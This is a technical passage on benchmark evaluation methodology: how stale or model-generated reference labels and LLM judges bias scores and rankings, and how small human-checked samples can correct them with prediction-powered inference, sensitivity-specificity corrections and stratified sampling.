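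The next step is to mark which references can change and how soon. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) classifies questions by how often their answers are expected to change and by whether that rate is stable. For facts with a recorded history, Elbadry and colleagues' baseline estimates the probability of a change within t years as 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the average number of past changes per year. A coaching job that changes hands every 18 months has a 49% chance of changing within a year, and an office that changes hands every four years has a 22% chance. The formula assumes that changes come at random, so for an elected office it's better to look up the date of the next election.

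A model with web search can re-check the references, but a person should review every case where its answer differs from the stored one. Suppose 80 of 200 time-sensitive references are stale and the model's answer after searching is wrong 10% of the time. Its answer will differ from about 12 of the 120 references that are still right, so the person has roughly 90 cases to review instead of 200. Up to 8 stale references may go unnoticed if the search finds an old page that supports them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) measures a related risk, that a model which answers correctly from its own knowledge will switch to a wrong answer after reading an outdated document. Restricting the search to sources from the right period reduces both risks. If the answer is calculated from public data, storing the program that calculates it, as *LiveSearch* does, is safer than storing the result.

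After changing a reference, the evaluator should keep the old one with its dates. The evaluator should grade a candidate's 2025 answer by what was true in 2025, unless the purpose is to find out which candidate is most useful today.

Updating a benchmark doesn't necessarily overturn earlier results. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, re-judged a benchmark of searches through technical documentation a year after the first version. All but one of the questions could still be answered from the newer documents, and the search models ranked in nearly the same order. The study tested document search and used new judgments for the newer documents, so it doesn't show that rankings hold when nobody updates the labels.

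The evaluator should record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings with every score. Guo also recommends rechecking any pass mark against human decisions for each new version. An open model can be stored and used unchanged for years. If the judge is a closed model, the evaluator should keep the candidates' answers as well as their scores, so that a new version of the judge can re-grade the old answers before anyone compares them with new ones.

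## What wrong reference labels do to scores and rankings

Wrong reference labels make candidates lose some points and gain others. These losses and gains partly cancel out, but the net effect differs between candidates, so wrong labels can change the ranking as well as the scores.

### Judge bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, use three numbers to describe how a judge or a set of model-made labels grades one candidate:

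- b is the candidate's true score, the share of its answers that are correct.
- p is the probability that a correct answer is accepted.
- q is the probability that a wrong answer is rejected.

Correct answers make up a share b of the total, and the candidate loses points on the fraction 1 − p of them that the grading rejects. Wrong answers make up 1 − b, and it gains points on the fraction 1 − q that the grading accepts. The judge bias is the gain minus the loss:

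judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

For the judge that rejected 5 of a candidate's 70 correct answers and accepted 10 of its 30 wrong ones, p is about 0.93 and q about 0.67. If p and q stay the same for other candidates, the bias still depends on how good they are:

| True score | Points gained on wrong answers | Points lost on correct answers | Judge bias | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
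| 50% | 16.7 | 3.6 | +13.1 | 63.1% |
| 70% | 10.0 | 5.0 | +5.0 | 75.0% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.4 | −3.1 | 86.9% |

The judge is no more lenient with the weakest candidate than with the others, but that candidate has more wrong answers for it to accept. The order is still right, but the gap between the first and last candidates has shrunk from 40 points to 24. When p and q are the same for every candidate, each gap is multiplied by p + q − 1 (here about 0.6), and the order stays the same as long as p + q is greater than 1. Rankings are more likely to be wrong when p or q differs between candidates, which easily happens when the references come from a model.

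### How a better model can get a lower score

Dorner and colleagues prove that model-generated labels can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a reference model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Candidates A and B also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. The table compares them with a perfect candidate.

| Candidate | Correct answers that match the reference | Correct answers that don't | Wrong answers that match the reference | True score | Proxy score |
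|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 95% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

With only two options, a candidate and a reference that are both wrong must have chosen the same option. A therefore loses 5 points on correct answers but gains 15 on wrong ones. Any candidate that is right wherever the reference model is right will match the reference on those questions, and also on every question the candidate gets wrong:

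proxy score = accuracy of the reference model + (1 − b)

Each additional correct answer lowers the score, so the ranking is exactly backwards. B's proxy score happens to equal its true score, so an evaluator who checked only B would find nothing wrong. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong order.

The proof assumes that the candidates never miss a question the reference model gets right. This assumption is extreme, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which a better classifier was right in most cases where a weaker one was.

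Suppose instead that the candidates' errors are independent of the reference model's. A then matches the reference on 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of the questions, and B on 74%. Both scores are far too low, but the order is right. Dorner and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of models on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, hardly changed when they used labels that were right only 60% of the time and were otherwise a random wrong option. Whether the candidates share the reference's errors can affect the ranking more than how many labels are wrong.

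### Wrong references that still give the right verdict

When a question has more than two options, a wrong candidate answer can differ from a wrong reference, and the evaluator then correctly marks the answer wrong. Suppose the 100 questions have four options and A's and B's wrong answers match the wrong references a third of the time. A's proxy score is then 85%, instead of the 95% it would be if they always matched, and 90 of the 100 verdicts on A are right even though only 80 of the references are.

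Having more answer options makes the distortion smaller but doesn't restore the order in this case. B gets 83.3% and the perfect candidate still gets 80%, because both already get every question with a correct reference right. More options can restore the order only if the better candidate also does better on those questions. Suppose candidate C is right on 74 of the 80 questions with correct references and 4 of the other 20, for a true score of 78%. Candidate D is right on 77 and 10 of these, for a true score of 87%. Their proxy scores depend on how often their wrong answers match a wrong reference.

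| Wrong answers that match a wrong reference | C's proxy score | D's proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| All (two options) | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 60% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| 42% | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| One third (random choice among three wrong options) | 79.3% | 80.3% |
| None | 74.0% | 77.0% |

D comes out ahead only if fewer than half of these wrong answers match. Kim and colleagues found average match rates of 60% on a leaderboard with four-option questions and 42% on one with mostly ten-option questions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that four options are enough to protect a ranking.

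Wrong labels do less harm when the answers are open-ended numbers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions without using the correct answers. A response earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer among 64 samples, and 0 otherwise. At the start of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 problems, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

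The rewards were so accurate because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. Suppose the correct answer is 204, and ten responses give 73 three times, 204 once and six other numbers once each. The label is then 73, so three wrong responses earn a reward and the correct one doesn't. The other six correctly earn nothing, so 60% of the rewards are right. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which describes a related method, reports the same pattern on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct.

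A high share of correct rewards is less reassuring for an evaluator. In the example, the true score is 10% but the proxy score is 30%, and the one correct response gets no credit. Grading against a wrong label always marks the correct answer wrong, however many wrong answers it also marks wrong. Wrong labels can also harm training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and becomes more common with each round.

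Zuo and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of six models by 5 to 27 percentage points on AIME, but changed it by only −1.4 to +4.9 points on GPQA, where each question has four options. We would expect this difference if the method works partly because wrong answers are scattered, since they can't scatter as widely across four options. But Zuo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the models may simply have known too little about the GPQA questions.

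### What a high agreement rate guarantees

Labels made by real models can also put models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues first graded Claude Sonnet and two fictitious improved versions, made by correcting some of its wrong answers, against GPT-4's answers, which were right on 84% of MMLU. They present the result as an illustration of how a ranking can reverse. Then they graded the ten best models on the Helm leaderboard of July 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, against the answers of Llama-3 70B, which were 79% accurate. The order changed greatly but didn't fully reverse. Llama-3 70B was one of the ten, and it came first because a model always matches all of its own labels.

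Labels that are right about 80% of the time can still produce these results, because an overall rate of correct verdicts doesn't show whether the mistakes raise or lower a candidate's score. Suppose a judge agrees with human experts on 85% of every candidate's answers, the rate that Dorner and colleagues cite for MT-Bench. The other 15% could all be wrong answers that the judge accepts, which would raise a candidate with a true score of 60% to 75%. For another candidate, they could all be correct answers that the judge rejects, which would lower a true score of 89% to 74%.

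Only a gap of more than 30 points, twice the disagreement rate, guarantees the right order. To guarantee it for two candidates 2 points apart, a common gap among leading models, the judge would need an agreement rate above 99% on each. These figures assume the worst case, and in practice the mistakes usually go in both directions. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they do, so an evaluator needs to know p and q for each candidate.

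A judge that accepts a random 90% of answers has no judge bias for a candidate that is right 90% of the time, and by chance it agrees with the experts on 82% of that candidate's answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But it also scores every other candidate at about 90%, so it can't rank them. The labels that were right only 60% of the time ranked models far better, because a correct answer was still much more likely than a wrong one to match them.

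### Candidates that share the reference model's mistakes

Two candidates with the same true score can get quite different proxy scores. Suppose again that the references are right on 80 of 100 questions, and that two candidates are each right on 65 of those and on 5 of the other 20. Both have a true score of 70%. On the 15 questions where both the candidate and the reference are wrong, the first candidate gives the reference's wrong answer 12 times and the second gives it 3 times. The first gets a proxy score of 77% and the second gets 68%.

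Kim and colleagues tested which models gain from wrong reference labels by using one model's answers as the labels for the other models on Helm. They did this with the most accurate model from each company in turn. Each reference model inflated the scores of less accurate models and lowered those of more accurate ones. Models from the reference model's own company often gained the most.

Stronger candidates lose points, as expected, because many of their extra correct answers are on questions the reference gets wrong. Weaker candidates' gains are better evidence that they share mistakes with the reference. If errors were unrelated, a candidate that answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly would score only about 43% against labels from a reference model that is right on 80%. It would match the labels on 40% of the questions by being right and on another 3% by making the same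 mistake.

A reference model from a different company can still make the same errors as the candidate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. If either model supplied the reference labels for the other, wrong answers would be marked correct on about a fifth of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. They recommend using verified answers to measure the error separately for each pair of candidate and reference model.

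When the references are majority labels, candidates that share the majority's mistakes gain. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes an example from 2001. Soboroff and two colleagues took the documents that search engines had returned and labelled a random selection of them as relevant, which made the best engines look like the worst.

Other researchers later explained that the random labels favoured documents that many engines had found, and that both the best and the worst engines tended to find documents that the others missed. Similarly, when eleven language models sorted news articles by topic, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate but came tenth in agreement with the majority.

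Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are, called CAPA. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Here, chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For a reference model that is right 80% of the time and a candidate that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, it is

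0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.58.

The two candidates with equal true scores gave the same answer as the reference model on 77% and 68% of the questions, so their CAPA values are (0.77 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.45 and (0.68 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.24. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for all the options, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time, whereas comparing only their top choices would count them as disagreeing completely.

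In this example, observed agreement is the proxy score, so a candidate more similar to the reference model must score higher. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity also matters when a judge decides whether an answer is correct without a reference. Nine judges graded free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Goel and colleagues measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge from answers to the same questions in multiple-choice form.

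Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

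These results show a correlation and don't prove that similarity causes higher scores. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because a model may be more or less accurate on multiple-choice questions than in free text. The judges were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the effect of similarity tended to be larger for the smaller ones. But newer judges can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, from September 2026, found that language models' errors correlated with those of another kind of judge, called decision models. Using each company's more capable models didn't remove the correlation.

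### When rankings survive

Wrong labels do little harm to a ranking if there are few of them and the candidates' true scores are far apart. If the comparison with the reference is reliable, only wrong references can produce wrong verdicts, so a candidate's score is off by at most the share of references that are wrong. With 2% wrong references, any two candidates whose true scores are more than 4 points apart will be in the right order. With 20%, the guarantee requires a gap of more than 40 points, although a much smaller gap will often be enough.

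Model-made labels also work better for candidates much weaker than the reference model. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have correct references, and such a candidate improves by ten correct answers, spread evenly over the 100 questions. Eight of the new answers add a point each and the other two lower the score by at most a point each, so the proxy score rises by at least 6 points. A candidate that already answers all 80 correctly can improve only on the other 20, where another correct answer either leaves the score unchanged or lowers it by a point. Labels that ranked one generation of models correctly may therefore not rank the next one correctly.

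Results from search engines show the same contrast between wide and narrow gaps. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) compares two rankings of 75 systems from a 2024 competition. One ranking used people's judgements of which passages were relevant to each query, and the other used judgements from Umbrela, a tool based on a language model. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was 0.89 over all 75 systems, so about 5% of pairs changed places. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, and 24% of pairs changed places.

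Very poor systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, so including them raises the correlation. The 0.89 correlation is therefore little help in deciding which of the leading systems is best. But people judged only 27 queries, so the human ranking of the top systems is uncertain too, and chance may explain some of the swaps.

A ranking can also become unreliable once developers use the grading model in their own systems. One team deliberately used language-model judgments to choose its results, and its system came 5th under Umbrela's labels but 28th under the human ones. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using Umbrela's ratings to reorder its results. This generally improved the systems' scores on the human labels, but tau among the top 60 fell from about 0.85 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of passages, twelve systems scored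 above 0.95 on Umbrela's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 on the human labels.

An evaluation can't show that a candidate model is better than the answer key. Soboroff points out that this also applies to human labels, because a system gets no credit for finding something the human assessors missed. With model-generated labels, the limit is the reference model's performance, which a newer candidate may already have passed. A drop in the candidate's score against these labels can then mean that it has become worse or that it has stopped making the reference model's mistakes. To find out which, someone has to check the answers on which the candidate and the reference model disagree.

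## Correcting scores with a small human-checked sample

An evaluator can correct a candidate's proxy score without having people check every answer. A random sample of a few hundred shows how far off the proxy score is on average. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the sample at random from all the candidate's answers.
2. Have people verify the sampled answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence them. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, make this a rule in their procedure for choosing judges, though they haven't yet carried out that step.
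3. Compare the human verdicts with the proxy's verdicts on the same answers.
4. Use the difference to correct the proxy score on the remaining answers.
5. Report the corrected score with an interval, the size of the sample and the judge's error rates.

Suppose a candidate answers 2,200 questions, a judge grades all the answers, and people check a random 200 of them. The proxy score on the other 2,000 is 80%. The verdicts on the 200 are as follows.

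| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 130 | 26 | 156 |
| **Judge rejects** | 10 | 34 | 44 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The estimate of the true score from the human labels alone is 70%. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 63.6% to 76.4%.

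The uncorrected proxy score has a much smaller standard error, 0.009, because it comes from 2,000 answers. Its interval runs from 78.2% to 81.8%, which excludes the human estimate, and more verdicts would only narrow it around the wrong value. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, therefore warns against ever running statistical tests on raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was often highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", so the correction is still needed when agreement is high.

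### Prediction-powered inference

On the 200 checked answers, the judge accepted 78% and people accepted 70%, so the judge's rate was 8 points too high. Subtracting this difference from the proxy score on the other answers gives 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. Statisticians introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. It gives the right score on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the sample is random.

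The standard error combines the chance error in the 2,000 verdicts with the chance error in the correction:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + 0.1736 / 200) = 0.031

The 0.1736 is the variance of the judge's error, which is +1 on 26 answers, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. The result is only slightly better than the 0.032 from the human labels alone. This judge is wrong so often that measuring its average error takes nearly as many human labels as measuring the score directly. With a worse judge, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

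The solution is to give the judge's verdicts less weight:

estimate = human score + w × (proxy score on the other answers − proxy score on the checked answers)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the 0.72 above. Dorner and colleagues give the weight that minimises the standard error. It is the covariance between human and judge verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts and by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of checked answers and N the number of others. Here it is

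w = 0.104 / (1.1 × 0.1716) = 0.55.

The table of verdicts shows why the weight is well below 1. People accepted 83% of the answers the judge accepted and 23% of those it rejected, so each additional answer the judge accepts suggests only about 0.6 more correct answers. Dividing by 1.1 allows for chance variation in the 2,000 verdicts.

With this weight, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.711 and the standard error is 0.028. An evaluator would need about 275 human labels to get the same precision without the judge, so the judge's verdicts save the evaluator from collecting about 75 more.

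### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older method, from Rogan and Gladen (1978), estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The method uses p and q from the previous section, usually called *sensitivity* (the share of correct answers the judge accepts) and *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it rejects). In the example, sensitivity is 130/140 (92.9%) and specificity is 34/60 (56.7%).

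If the true score is b, the judge should accept 0.929b + 0.433(1 − b) of all answers. Setting this equal to 0.80 and solving for b gives

b = (0.80 + 0.567 − 1) / (0.929 + 0.567 − 1) = 0.74.

The standard error is about 0.050, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the sensitivity and specificity correction has the same form as prediction-powered inference, but with a weight of 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 2.02 here.

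| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 70.0% | 3.2 points | 63.6–76.4% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.55 | 71.1% | 2.8 points | 65.7–76.5% |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1 | 72.0% | 3.1 points | 66.0–78.0% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 2.02 | 74.0% | 5.0 points | 64.2–83.9% |

The estimates differ only because the methods adjust differently for the judge accepting 80% of the unchecked answers but 78% of the checked ones. The sensitivity and specificity method treats this 2-point gap as a real difference in quality and doubles it to 4 points, because this judge's errors shrink gaps in true score by about half. But the gap between a random sample of 200 and the remaining answers could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3 points. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight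 allows for this chance variation.

Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the human-checked sample is random. Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026) prove that its variance is strictly smaller than that of the sensitivity and specificity correction when samples are large, and they find the same in simulations.

The older method, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, has an advantage when the human labels come from a different set of answers than the one being scored. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. The older method assumes only that the judge's rate of accepting correct answers and its rate of accepting wrong answers are each the same in both sets, so the sets can contain different shares of correct answers.

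Suppose the human labels came from an earlier test on which the candidate was right only half the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have accepted 68.1% of those answers, 18.1 points too many. Subtracting 18.1 points from the new proxy score of 80% would give 61.9%, while the sensitivity and specificity method would still give 74%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only their estimate, out of five tested, stayed unbiased under this kind of change. But a judge may also become less accurate when the questions get harder, and then neither method's assumption holds.

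The method is worthwhile only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and grades an unlimited number of answers. By Lee and colleagues' formula, both rates must be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than a score from the human labels alone. At 90%, the corrected score is more precise for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

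### Using one human sample for several candidates

An evaluator might measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every candidate, since they seem to describe the judge rather than the candidate. Fiedler tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

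| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each candidate | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, separate for each candidate | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

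In biology, the shared correction was worse than no correction. It put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true gap. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 means no information. Prediction-powered inference put the better model ahead but overestimated the gap, and its interval also excluded the true value.

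Fiedler recommends reporting each candidate's sensitivity and specificity separately, with intervals, and making weaker claims if the sum of the two is close to 1 or differs between candidates. But checking this requires human labels for every candidate, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling from sharing one correction. In maths, the shared correction produced a difference between the two candidates when there was almost no real difference, even though the judge's quality didn't clearly differ between them.

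Sharing can work when the judges make similar mistakes on every candidate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 left an error of up to 14.8% in a model's score. Rejecting feedback if at least four judges objected cut the maximum error to 2.8%, and a statistical model of each judge's error rates cut it to 1.2%. The statistical model required people to annotate five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours. Only six models had human annotations, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks or newer models.

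Evaluators can avoid the problem if each question has one short correct answer. People establish the correct answers to the 200 sampled questions once, and a program can then calculate every candidate's true score on them, so each candidate gets its own correction without further human work. When the answers are explanations or reports, people usually have to read each candidate's responses.

### How many human labels a judge can save

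Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on such corrections. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, each human label can count as at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.30, so the 200 human labels can count as at most about 286, and the 2,000 verdicts already bring them to 275. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a random sample and treats the judge's verdicts as yes-or-no data.

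They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the candidate's true score. In that case, using the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. The condition usually holds when an older model judges a newer, better one.

Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge is 90% accurate, so the judge's mistakes are as common as wrong answers. If the judge rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones, half of its ten rejections are mistakes, and 200 human labels would be worth at most 249. If it instead catches every wrong answer but also rejects ten correct ones, half of its 20 rejections are still mistakes, and the labels would be worth at most 360.

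The reference labels barely reduce the human checking needed when the candidate is right on every question the reference model gets right. In the two-option example from the previous section, candidate B had a true score of 90% and the reference labels were 80% accurate. With those labels as the proxy, 200 human-checked answers would give an estimate at most as precise as 203 human-checked answers alone. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain in cases like this is at most 12.5%.

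A judge that is more accurate than the candidate doesn't guarantee a large saving either. In the worked example, the judge is right on 82% of the answers and the candidate on 70%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. A looser version of the limit allows a factor of 3.3, but the actual maximum is 1.43.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving from the correlations they observed:

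- On MMLU, it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.
- On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model they considered judged the weakest.

They also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, using a stronger model to judge GPT-4. The number of human labels needed fell by more than half in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no consistently helped, but the reduction was still less than half when the candidate was stronger than the judge.

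All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, but the limit depends only on how a judge compares with its candidate, so it applies equally to newer pairs. It doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The example's ρ² of 0.30 falls between these thresholds, which correspond to savings factors of at most 1.67 and 1.25 by the formula of Dorner and colleagues. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That is a very low minimum, since 15 labels would leave a standard error of about 12 percentage points for a candidate that is right 70% of the time.

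Measuring small differences takes many human labels, even with a good correction. Distinguishing two candidates whose true scores are 2 points apart requires a standard error of about 1 point on the difference. With separate random samples and true scores near 70%, that takes about 4,200 human labels per candidate. Using a judge like the one in the example would reduce this to about 2,900 at best. Checking both candidates' answers to the same questions usually reduces it further, because both tend to do better on the easier ones.

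### Accepting some bias to reduce chance error

The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so another option is to accept a small bias in return for less chance error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity that best explains all the verdicts, including those on answers people haven't checked. They restrict the judge's sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges calculated from the human sample.

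In the worked example, the ranges would be roughly 90 to 95% for sensitivity and 49 to 64% for specificity. Without the restriction, the best fit is a true score of 71.1%, a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 54.0%. Both rates are already inside their ranges, so the restriction doesn't change the estimates. It matters when a small sample would otherwise produce implausible rates.

Shen and colleagues measured the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which includes both bias and chance error. On toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A 9% reduction is equivalent to adding about 10% more human labels, or 20 labels to a sample of 200. A version that estimates the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced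 the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the responses. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

These experiments used weak candidates, such as Alpaca-7B. The method also uses the same human labels to set the ranges and to estimate the score, so the theory doesn't fully cover it. If the ranges are wrong, the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The method is therefore most useful when human labels are very scarce.

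### Choosing which answers people check

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels by using the judge's scores to draw the sample. In *stratified sampling*, they group the answers by judge score, sample from each group in proportion to its size, and weight each group's average human label by that size. This prevents the sample from having, by chance, too many or too few answers that the judge scored highly.

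In the worked example, the evaluator could check 160 of the answers that the judge accepted and 40 of those it rejected. If people accept 83.3% of the first group and 22.7% of the second, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.227 = 0.712. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight gives almost the same result, because both methods use the fact that people accept a larger share of the answers the judge accepts than of those it rejects.

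Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each step adds. They took datasets with complete human labels, hid the labels, revealed only those that each method selected, and compared the resulting estimates with the average of all the human labels. With a quarter of the labels revealed, sampling without score groups gave 7 to 62% more squared error on human preferences than sampling from ten score groups, and almost three times as much for one question-answering system.

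Once the sample used ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a proportional sample and the weighted human average, which is simpler than any of the corrections. Fewer groups are better when there are few labels. In one dataset with four kinds of task and 100 labels in total, ten groups per task would have left most groups with only two labels, and five per task worked better.

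An evaluator might also assign more of the human checks to answers for which the judge's scores seem uncertain. This reduced the squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, in one case by half, but increased it by 72% for another. For that system, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a group of answers, but people accepted only 77% of them. The rule had cut the checks in that group from 25 to 5 because the judge's scores seemed so certain. More accurate scores also didn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

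### Finding wrong labels

Evaluators can also use human checks to find and repair wrong labels, but they should then choose different answers to check. In the finance test described earlier, errors were most common among the tenth of the answers with low consistency. To find as many errors as possible with 200 checks, the evaluator should check only answers from that group. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the evaluator should make the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The low-consistency group would then get about 38 checks and the others 162.

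Human labels also contain errors, and models can help find them. The evaluator has several models answer the benchmark's questions, then asks people to recheck the items on which most models contradict the existing label. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification (2025)* describes a small review of this kind, in which researchers re-examined 46 items where OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o, rather than a majority of models, had disagreed with the human label.

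| Who was right | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The human label | 21 | 17 |
| The model | 10 | 13 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |
| **Total disagreements** | 35 | 31 |

For each model, the human label was wrong in 14 of the disagreements, which was 40% of them for one model and 45% for the other. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a label but not to replace it automatically, since the label was right more often than not.

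Nobody checked the items on which the models agreed with the label, so a wrong label that matches a common mistake by the models would not be reviewed. Repairs of this kind also tend to raise the scores of the models that flagged the items, because the review can change their answers from wrong to right but not from right to wrong. Flagging items with models that are not being evaluated reduces this advantage, but some of it can remain if those models make the same errors as the evaluated ones.

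The error rate among flagged items is also a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected image benchmark items that models got wrong, and those left after its strictest filters were mostly mislabeled or showed several objects. Most correction methods can't handle items selected this way either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these methods generally assume a random or otherwise fixed sampling scheme, and that selective labelling requires special versions.

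After checking the labels that most models contradict, an evaluator can estimate the overall error rate by checking a random sample of the rest. Suppose most models contradict the label on 50 of 1,000 items, and people find that 20 of those labels are wrong. The error rate among the 50 is 40%, but this shows only that at least 2% of all the labels are wrong. People then check a random 200 of the other 950 items and find two more errors. That suggests about 10 errors among the 950, or about 30 in total, for an overall rate of about 3%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in 200 are compatible with anything from 2 to about 34 errors among the 950.

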